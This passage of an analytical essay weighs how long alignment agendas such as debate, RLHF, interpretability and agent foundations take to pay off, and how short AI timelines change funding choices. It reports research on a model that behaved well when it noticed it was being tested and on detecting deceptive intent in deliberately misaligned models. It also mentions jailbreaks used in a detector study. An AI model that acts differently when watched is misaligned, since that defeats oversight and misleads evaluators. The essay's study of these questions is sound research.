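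Experiments on debate have given mixed results. An early study found that two-turn debates did not help human judges answer hard reading questions, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a benefit. Later experiments have also used language models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reported favourable results, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker models. The latter study accounted for what judges believed beforehand, so it did not count a judge who already knew the answer as a success for debate.

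That difference could decide whether debate is practical. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. If a person had to follow a debate for every comparison, training would be slow and expensive, so a developer would want AI to judge most of the debates.

Governments have taken an interest in debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Neither is a case of a developer using debate. The 2026 study of human and AI judges still calls debate a proposed approach and says that existing alignment methods depend on human feedback. On that evidence, debate has had no payoff yet, although a company could be using it without saying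 so.

### The lags compared

| Method | First statement | First models able to test it | First use | Years from statement | Years from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, counted from TAMER | 2008 | 2019 | 2022 | 14 | 3 |
| RLHF, counted from deep networks | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 5 | 3 |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | About 2022 | 2023 | 1 or less | About 1 |
| Debate | 2018 | About 2023 | Still a proposal | 8 so far | About 3 so far |

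The dates for the first suitable models are judgements. Knox and Stone could test their idea on Tetris immediately, but the version that companies use needed a fluent language model, so the table measures the lag for RLHF from GPT-2. For debate, the table uses 2023, roughly when chatbots became able to sustain an argument. That date could reasonably be earlier, since people can play the debaters.

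RLHF took 14 years from its first description to reach use, which would be fairly quick for a medical treatment, where the median was 24 years. Counted from 2017, it took five years, close to Mansfield's average of seven for industrial products. Debate's eight years would not be unusual in medicine.

These comparisons rest on two completed lags, and they are biased towards short lags because the field is young. An alignment idea from 2010 that takes 30 years to reach use cannot appear among the successes until 2040. Averaging the completed cases today will therefore give a short lag even if most good ideas in the field take much longer.

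### Methods that companies wanted anyway

Both methods that reached use also made products better. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF improved the helpfulness of OpenAI's models more than making them 100 times larger did, and that it took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They also warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that makes a model worse at other things. Their first version had such a tax, and they removed most of it by mixing in some of the original training data.

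Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted a chatbot that follows instructions, but it would have less reason to pay for a method whose only benefit is to catch rare deception in a future system. The time RLHF and constitutional AI took to reach use is therefore a poor guide to how long such methods will take. Debate could reach use quickly or slowly. Developers may adopt it quickly for commercial reasons if it helps them train models on work that people find hard to check, such as long proofs or large programs.

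It is also unclear whether RLHF has had its payoff. If its purpose was to make language models do what users ask, the payoff came in 2022. But Stiennon and colleagues also had a longer-term concern, that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. Ouyang's team acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. The payoff for that second purpose has not yet come. A funder who hears that an agenda could succeed "as fast as RLHF" should ask which of the two purposes the agenda shares.

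### How long the whole field needs

Some people argue about how long alignment as a whole would take. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a section of the supplement, says that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough. It also says that three hundred years of work without seeing what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter would very likely produce a wrong theory.

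The supplement gives an example from astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes round the Earth and gave up the idea only after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With ASI, the evidence that a theory is wrong might be a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Neither number comes from data, so funders should not use either to estimate a lag. The point about retries is more useful. RLHF improved through retries. For example, researchers saw models copying sentences in 2019 and changed how they worked with labelers. Those mistakes were harmless and easy to see. The disagreement is over how many lessons from such systems will still hold for much more capable ones. Galileo's case doesn't settle it, because his evidence came from a better instrument and put nobody in danger. His case is equally a reason to look for safe ways to get evidence early.

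A common reply to pessimism about the field's progress is that hardly anyone has worked on it. One rough estimate from the early 2020s was that 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. If the number grew by the same percentage each year, they did only about 430 researcher-years of work over the decade, half of it in the last two years. Lenat thought a single AI project, Cyc, would need 350 person-years. A field of 150 people would do 430 researcher-years of work in under three years.

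Given these figures, ten years without a solution is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable. But researcher-years can overstate how much useful work a growing field has done. Newcomers take up experienced researchers' time, large groups tend to converge on the same few ideas, and some critics complained that the field's growth had brought many new groups but almost no new agendas. The usual response to the worry about conformity is that many small independent groups can explore more than one large group, but that depends on funders being willing to support groups that disagree.

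The field's small size also doesn't excuse slow progress on an agenda that has had plenty of staff. Author lists give a crude idea of how unequally effort has been spread across agendas. The first debate paper had three authors and the 2025 protocol had six, while InstructGPT had 20 and constitutional AI had 51. These counts can overstate the effort because companies often credit people for small contributions, so a funder judging debate should ask how many people have worked on it full-time since 2018.

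## Two disputed verdicts: mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations

Researchers have already judged mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, in some cases judging their own work. Both agendas are about as old as the one the funder has to judge, and researchers have published enough on each to compare its promises with its results.

### From car detectors to sparse autoencoders

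Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he recalls that Chris Olah and others began with networks that recognise images. They found single neurons that responded to cars or wheels, and could sometimes see how these worked together. For example, a car neuron responded more strongly when wheel neurons were active below it.

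In 2020 Olah and colleagues generalized such findings in *Zoom In*. They proposed that networks are built from features people can understand, that connected features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these claims speculative and set no date for a payoff.

Researchers hoped mechanistic interpretability would help alignment by catching problems that a model's behaviour would hide. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers, and Amodei compares questioning it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

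In 2021 his company's researchers moved on to language models and got stuck. Most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. By 2023 Anthropic and others had a way around it, the sparse autoencoder, which they adapted from signal processing. A common version learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

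‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active concepts)

Here x is the network's internal activity at one point in a text, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The setting λ controls the penalty for each concept the autoencoder uses. A low total means that a few concepts reproduce the activity well, but the network itself may not use those concepts.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found at most 3% of them. His team could also trace some chains of features. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin.

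### The experiment behind DeepMind's decision

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything that simpler tools could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would ever achieve its ambitious aims, it should already make some new task possible. They chose to test it on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

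To make the task hard, the researchers added jailbreaks, wording that tricks a model into complying, to some harmful requests. They also put harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the text's words. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

The simple alternative was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. A detector built from a few meaningful concepts seemed more likely to work on unfamiliar prompts.

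Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar set. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from that set, it scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single concept from the autoencoder could not even fit the training prompts. Detectors that combined about 20 concepts did fit them, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. More training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

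The autoencoders also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have identified them by question marks alone. The team corrected the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well.

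It is unclear how much the failed prediction counts against sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues later doubted that even a perfect autoencoder would have passed the test, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Suppose a useless tool would have passed 10% of the time. If a sound tool would have passed 60% of the time, failure multiplies the odds that the tool is sound by 0.44. If a sound tool would have passed only 30% of the time, the multiplier is 0.78, and the failure is much weaker evidence against the tool.

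Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change direction. They were also influenced by other groups' disappointing results on classification, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and steering models' behaviour. These results were not all independent, since two DeepMind researchers also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. In March 2025 the team announced that it would deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least in the short term. It kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and moved to other interpretability projects, such as comparing models before and after training.

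### The case from years of effort

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published the AI Frontiers commentary in which they called the whole agenda misguided. They correctly report in the website version that DeepMind had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, but in the newsletter version they write that it had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability. A funder who read only the newsletter would think that a leading team had given up on the field.

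They argue from experience, citing a series of methods that looked good at first. Images that showed what excited a neuron seemed to reveal its role, until researchers noticed that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2021 another group found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in a language model, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind spent months in 2023 locating the parts of a large model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

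These cases are good evidence that researchers in the field often mistook an attractive picture for an explanation. They are weaker evidence about reverse-engineering, because some of the methods involved, such as saliency maps, are not meant to find a mechanism.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the length of the effort, which they put at more than a decade in one place and a decade and a half in another. Other starting points give much shorter periods:

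| Clock starts | Years by May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Early work on image networks, 2014 | 11 |
| General claims about circuits, 2020 | 5 |
| Work on language models at Anthropic, 2021 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2023 | 2 |

The 11-year figure is fair evidence against the claim that nobody has tried, but it is a poor guide to whether sparse autoencoders, or any other method for language models, had enough time.

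Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument does not depend on how much time the research has had. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. One reply is that a person needs to understand only the part of the model that bears on a particular question. A commenter on a later defence of the agenda counters that, to be certain about one behaviour, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it.

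I think that exchange is central to the dispute over whether the agenda's premise is false, and that the answer depends on how much certainty people need. The compression argument is strong against complete understanding, but partial understanding can still be useful, just as a doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without being able to explain the whole body.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. In their commentary, they describe it as work their own side has done, so they have a stake in the comparison, just as researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have a stake in their own comparisons.

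### A forecast with dates

A month before that commentary, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. If he is right, the full payoff will come between 2030 and 2035, or 16 to 21 years after the early work on images.

Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the diagnostic tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems it was most needed for. He recognised the problem and described a race between interpretability and AI progress. Among other remedies, he proposed that democratic countries use chip export controls to gain a lead of a year or two and devote some of it to interpretability. That would help, but it would not close even a three-year gap. He was relying partly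 on each advance being useful before the work was complete.

Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the most useful forecast either side has made, because its deadline is soon. But unless someone decides now which problems count, who plants or finds them, and what share a team must detect, supporters and critics will both be able to claim they were right. Anthropic had already tried one suitable format, in which one group deliberately gave a model a flaw and other groups had to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

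### A narrower aim and a defence of the wider one

On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical safety problems. The team's best example of a practical success came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and behaved well when it noticed.

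Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, and that removing this may have caused some of the failures, but doubts that it did.

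If the research was meant to find problems that a model's behaviour hides, the audit can reasonably be counted as a payoff. It came 11 years after the early work on images and four years after Anthropic began on language models. But it did not require reverse-engineering the model, and DeepMind's team classes it as a use of the model's internals rather than as interpretability. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction, although the team would have predicted in 2024 that they would help. The successful method also resembles the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so the critics can claim some of the credit.

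The audit also supports one of the reasons defenders give for the delay, which is that a complementary input was missing. For years researchers had discussed models that behave differently in tests, but until 2025 they had seen only minor examples, so nobody could have developed and checked a remedy on a real model with the problem. That excuses slow progress on this use, but not the failure of sparse autoencoders on harmful prompts, where the models and data were available.

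Resistance is a less convincing explanation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that people in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. But several leading AI companies have funded interpretability teams, and Smith and colleagues suspected that researchers had put too much into sparse autoencoders.

Four days after Nanda's announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing messages from it, which yields a few clues at a time, and full understanding to stepping through the program and seeing which assumptions were wrong. He also thinks a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give a warning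 before it fails.

Gao's main evidence is that explanations have become simpler. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model works out which person a sentence refers to. The circuit they found included over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test of whether the explanation is complete.

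The improvement is real, but the results aren't fully comparable, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that his methods will extend to existing models, but this has yet to be shown. He also says that every current technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. For now, researchers can track progress only with weaker measures.

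Gao attributes part of the delay to researchers having little incentive to use stricter tests, which make their results look less impressive. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures suggests he is right, since it includes several striking claims that did not survive a harder test. But this is a reason to fund better testing rather than more of the same research.

Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, and his next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. One supporter replied that an agenda in this area is promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. By that standard, the ambitious agenda and DeepMind's preference for quicker returns can both be reasonable. DeepMind's researchers agree that some people should continue basic science, but disagree among themselves about how many.

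### What arrived in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's team published results that are harder to dismiss. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ideas that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did. They measured how much each pattern of internal activity affected the model's output, and averaged this over many contexts to cancel out one-off effects. They called the patterns they found the J-space.

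These patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but they matter a great deal for reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish text, it identified the text as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space entirely, Claude could hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex abilities.

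The method also revealed thoughts the model had not expressed. When researchers gave it fake search results, words such as "fraud" and "injection" appeared in the J-space even when its answer did not include them. The researchers also found signs of deceptive intent in models they had deliberately misaligned, on a prompt where nothing on the surface suggested it.

Anthropic invited outsiders to comment before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists call the work an important step for interpretability, but they are not neutral because their own theory of consciousness inspired much of it. Nanda's contribution carries more weight on this point because he replicated some findings on a model from outside Anthropic. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the method,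 also includes a small reproduction on an open model.

Researchers can now read some hidden content in a commercial model, change it, and get the change in behaviour they expected. Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 claim that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been roughly nonexistent is therefore no longer accurate. It is less clear that these methods can reliably detect harmful behaviour. The model carried on in Spanish regardless of changes to the J-space, which does not cover routine processing and so could miss a harmful habit that requires no deliberate reasoning. The clearest examples of deceptive intent also come from models trained to misbehave.

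The new results don't support the original premise either, because the researchers learned a lot from patterns spread across many neurons without explaining the whole network part by part.

### Agent foundations and logical induction

Agent foundations has produced fewer results and attracted fewer public attacks. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the agenda in a 2014 report for MIRI, arguing that people could not rely on a highly capable AI system without a better theory of how such a system should reason. Existing theories of rational choice, for example, assume an agent that stands outside its world and has unlimited time to think.

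The report mostly listed open problems, such as how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, how it could trust a successor more capable than itself, and what would make it accept correction from people. Soares and Fallenstein argued that answers would help make AI safe, but did not say when they expected them or what would show that the approach had failed.

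In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues largely solved the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved claims. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. They described a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement, and that price serves as the statement's probability.

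Garrabrant and colleagues defined a logical inductor as a market that no trader can exploit, and they proved that one exists. A trader here is any trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). It exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses.

Many sensible properties follow from this one condition. Suppose the market priced both a statement and its opposite at 45 cents. A trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents, knowing that exactly one would be worth a dollar, and make ten cents a day for as long as the mispricing lasted. A logical inductor cannot misprice them this way forever, so the two prices must eventually add up to a dollar. For similar reasons, it learns patterns in mathematical facts long before it can prove those facts. If no fast method can predict the digits of pi better than chance, it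 learns to give about a 10% chance that a distant digit is a 7.

This was an intermediate result by most standards. The agenda had included the problem two years earlier, and the answer was more general than earlier attempts. The result also changed the view of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In 2016 the foundation had given MIRI $500,000 despite a mostly unfavourable review of its papers by technical advisers. In 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. The foundation was still sceptical of the research as a whole, but now saw a better case that it might be extremely valuable.

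The result has had no payoff so far. The algorithm in the proof is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. More importantly, nobody has shown how to turn a logical inductor into a method for training or checking a neural network. When Garrabrant and Abram Demski described the agenda again in 2018, much of it still consisted of open problems. Later theory, including Garrabrant's 2021 work on inferring the order of events from data, produced new tools, but they have not been used in alignment.

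### MIRI's change of mind

MIRI's 2020 admission of failure was about the programme it had begun in 2017, not its public agenda of 2014. The two had much in common, including some of the same people and the belief that alignment needed new theory, so the failure of the 2017 programme is some evidence against the 2014 agenda, but not conclusive evidence.

In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and ended its agent foundations programme, arguing that alignment research would come too late unless governments slowed AI development. If they did, the same reasoning would make agent foundations work more attractive again.

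Other researchers have continued to work on agent foundations. They held a conference on it at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still lists active work. Because MIRI spends most of its money elsewhere, they need other funders.

The researcher who brought up Newton and Darwin in reply to Google DeepMind is among those who still see a future for such work. In the same discussion, he wrote that Yudkowsky and others no longer think a fundamental science of intelligence is plausible, and that he disagrees. He is trying to develop a theory of agents made of cooperating parts. He worries that younger researchers will give up on this kind of science before they know what they are giving up, because the field rewards small improvements that are easy to justify.

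Another participant replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress, and that many people do not think reducing the danger requires understanding intelligence from first principles. For these critics, the theory could be entirely correct and still not be worth the money, because other methods would be enough. RLHF partly supports their view, since companies made it work without solving any of the 2014 problems. This evidence is not decisive, because the agenda was always about systems more capable than those RLHF has been used on.

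### Is agent foundations premature?

Agent foundations fits Stent's definition of prematurity better than mechanistic interpretability does. Mathematicians can check its proofs, but no series of simple steps connects them to the neural networks that companies train. MIRI's critics and defenders could probably agree on that. As with memory transfer, the missing connection does not show whether the work is right.

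The defenders have more trouble saying what would remove the obstacle. The researcher who defends fundamental science blames the field's habits, but when he extends his account to the history of AI, he concedes that people can easily find past events to fit it. He suggests checking whether many scientists once avoided deep learning because it offered little insight into thinking. Evidence that they did could support his view of how fields go wrong, but it would not show that a theory of agents is within reach.

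Too little effort is a better explanation. Only a small group ever worked on the 2014 problems full-time, and five people made the progress on logical induction within two years of the report. But the pace since then is concerning. By Laudan's test, the agenda looked more promising in 2016 than it does in 2026, whereas mechanistic interpretability has had its most useful results since 2025.

If the funder's ten-year-old agenda is more like mechanistic interpretability, it makes sense to drop the methods that lost a fair test and keep funding the people who are finding uses for what they know. If it is more like agent foundations, another theorem about ideal agents would do little to settle the dispute. The team could instead use its theory to predict something about a trained model that other researchers do not expect, such as when the model will start to resist correction, and publish the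 prediction before running the experiment. A team that thinks today's models are the wrong test of its theory should say what kind of system would be the right one.

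## Adjusting the wait to short AI timelines

MIRI ended its agent foundations programme because it expected the results to come too late, not because of a judgement about the mathematics. To judge the ten-year-old agenda the same way, the funder needs a rough idea of how much time is left and how much work remains.

### What forecasters expect

The shortest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI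 systems. The forecasters took the report to imply that AI is already making AI progress about 1.7 times faster.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so a funder who expects a slowdown should use later dates. The forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. In August, according to the AI Futures Project, another member, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected the AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

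Other forecasts are later. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

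| Forecast | Made or reported | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, via TechBullion | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
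| Erdil, via Ord | March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, and only the November forecasts take METR's report into account. The funder should choose the event that sets the deadline for the agenda being judged. A method for supervising AI systems that do research has to be ready before companies rely on them, while a method for controlling far more capable systems may be needed a little later.

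### Whether a short timeline counts against an idea

The deadline does not affect how much years without a payoff lower the chance that an agenda is workable. After ten such years, the slow agenda (median lag 20 years) still has a 23% chance of being workable and the fast one (median lag five years) has a 10% chance, whether the deadline is 2028 or 2060.

Rapid AI progress is evidence against an idea only if the idea implied that such progress would not happen. Language models counted against Cyc for this reason, and they would have counted against it just as much if they had appeared 20 years later.

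The deadline does change the chance that a payoff arrives in time:

Chance of a payoff in time = chance that the agenda is workable × (1 − 2^(−T/m))

T is the number of years left and m is the median lag.

| Years left | Slow agenda | Fast agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 11.6% | 9.1% |

With five years left, the fast agenda is the better choice because, if it is workable, it has an even chance of paying off in that time. With 20 years left, the slow agenda is better because it is more likely to be workable and has time to pay off. The slow agenda overtakes the fast one at about 12 years.

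That comparison assumes the funder must choose one agenda and stay with it. If the slow team could pause without losing its people, the funder should start with the fast agenda even when the deadline is 20 years away. For the first four years, the fast agenda has the better chance of success in the coming year, starting at 1.3% against 0.8% for the slow one. Switching to the slow agenda after that gives about a 14% chance that either pays off, compared with 11.6% for the slow agenda alone.

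A short timeline also weakens the case for one more year of funding less than it seems to. If success is worth 200 times the yearly cost, next year's work on the slow agenda returns about 1.6 times its cost on average. That return is the same whether the deadline is two years away or 40, as long as developers could still use a result that arrived next year. If they need a year to adopt it, only the first of two remaining years is worth funding. A funder who expects AGI soon can therefore still renew the slow agenda. However, the fast agenda returns about 2.5 times its cost, so it should come first if there is money for only one.

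### Research that has to happen in stages

This reasoning works only if success could come in any year. Agent foundations might instead need someone to finish the theory, connect it to trained networks, turn it into a method and test that method on a large model. Suppose each of those stages takes five years on average and none can start until the one before it is finished. The average lag is 20 years, but the chance of meeting a deadline is very different from that of a project with the same average lag that could succeed at any time:

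| Years left | Success can come at any time | Four stages in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 78% | 85% |

These figures are for new projects that are certain to be workable. The first column is 1 − e^(−T/20). The second, with x = T/5, is:

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the project has finished three stages or fewer. The project can finish all four within five years only if nearly every stage goes unusually quickly. Over 30 years, fast and slow stages tend to balance out, and the staged project becomes the more reliable of the two.

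A new staged project with a 30% chance of being workable is a bad investment if the deadline is five years away. If a success is worth 200 times the project's yearly cost, the expected return on five years of funding is only about one year's cost. With a 20-year deadline, the expected return is about 34 times the yearly cost, for at most 20 years of spending. The first year's work has no payoff by itself, so its value depends on whether someone can complete the later stages in time.

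An old agenda may be closer to the end than a new one. With five years left, a workable project has an 8% chance of finishing if three stages remain, 26% if two remain and 63% if one remains. The funder should therefore ask the team how many stages are left and which of them depend on others. If all four stages could run at once, the chance of finishing within five years would rise from 1.9% to 16%. In agent foundations, running stages at once might mean testing parts of the theory on trained networks before the theory is complete.

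The length of the stages matters as much as their number. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares research of this kind to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish each storey before starting the next. He gives this as a reason to begin some research early, but it is the factor he is least sure about among those he discusses. He notes that business examples suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. If four stages took six months each on average, a workable project would almost certainly finish within five years. A team that asks for an early start should be able to say which stage takes years and why more people could not shorten it.

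### Planning for an uncertain deadline

It is tempting to reduce a timeline to its median and plan for that year. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the deadline is three years away, a 30% chance that it is ten and a 30% chance that it is 30. The median is ten years. The funder should calculate the chance of a payoff for each deadline, multiply it by the probability of that deadline and add up the results:

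| Deadline | Probability | Slow agenda | Fast agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 years | 30% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 30 years | 30% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Average | | 7.5% | 6.4% |

A funder who planned for the median deadline would choose the fast agenda, but the slow one has the better chance overall. The difference is larger for staged research. A new four-stage project that is certain to be workable has a 14% chance of finishing in ten years. Its average chance across the three deadlines is 30%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the deadline is 30 years away.

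Ord uses the same approach to decide whether to write another book, which he expects would take about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

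The answer depends heavily on whose timeline the funder uses. If the deadline is AI that can do all white-collar work, the range Lifland and colleagues give would leave a five-year project with at most 35–65% of its value. The project would probably keep less, because such AI could also arrive between 2028 and the project's end. Even after such a large cut, a project three times as good as the alternatives might still be worth doing.

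### Whether early deadlines deserve extra weight

The average above treats a payoff as equally valuable no matter when the deadline falls. Some people argue that funders should give early deadlines more weight than their probability alone would justify, because if powerful AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on alignment, so each person's contribution will matter more, and the risk that AI takes over will be higher. Some work for later deadlines can also wait, which supports this view, but hiring more people at the end can't make up for lost time on a project with four long stages.

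In its January 2026 reply, Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous but says this leaves out much of the comparison. More time would let the field accumulate money, researchers and knowledge. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to take up the problem, leaving less for any one funder to do.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world that follows is good. Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value, 29% above 2027 in one estimate and 54% in the other. They thought a very early date made it more likely that a few people would seize power, and a late one gave authoritarian governments more influence. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in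 the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that standard. It advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend effectively before 2027. That advice applies less to the funder in year ten, who is deciding whether to renew a team that could use the money at once. The estimates are also fragile. The people who made them say they could easily have put the short timeline first if they had done the exercise on a different day.

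The funder can check whether this dispute affects the decision. In the example with three possible deadlines, the fast agenda overtakes the slow one only if a payoff before the three-year deadline counts almost four times as much as a payoff before either of the others. Neglect might justify that much extra weight, but Forethought's estimates of the value of the future favor giving that payoff less weight. With timelines as short as those of November 2026, the fast agenda would need little or no extra weight.

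In 2014 Ord gave a different reason to delay some research. He argued that people who work on a problem long before it arrives may choose the wrong problem or approach, which he compared to being nearsighted. He thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He recommended spending more of the next decade on choosing a direction, gaining skills and building the field. At the time, expert surveys put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050.

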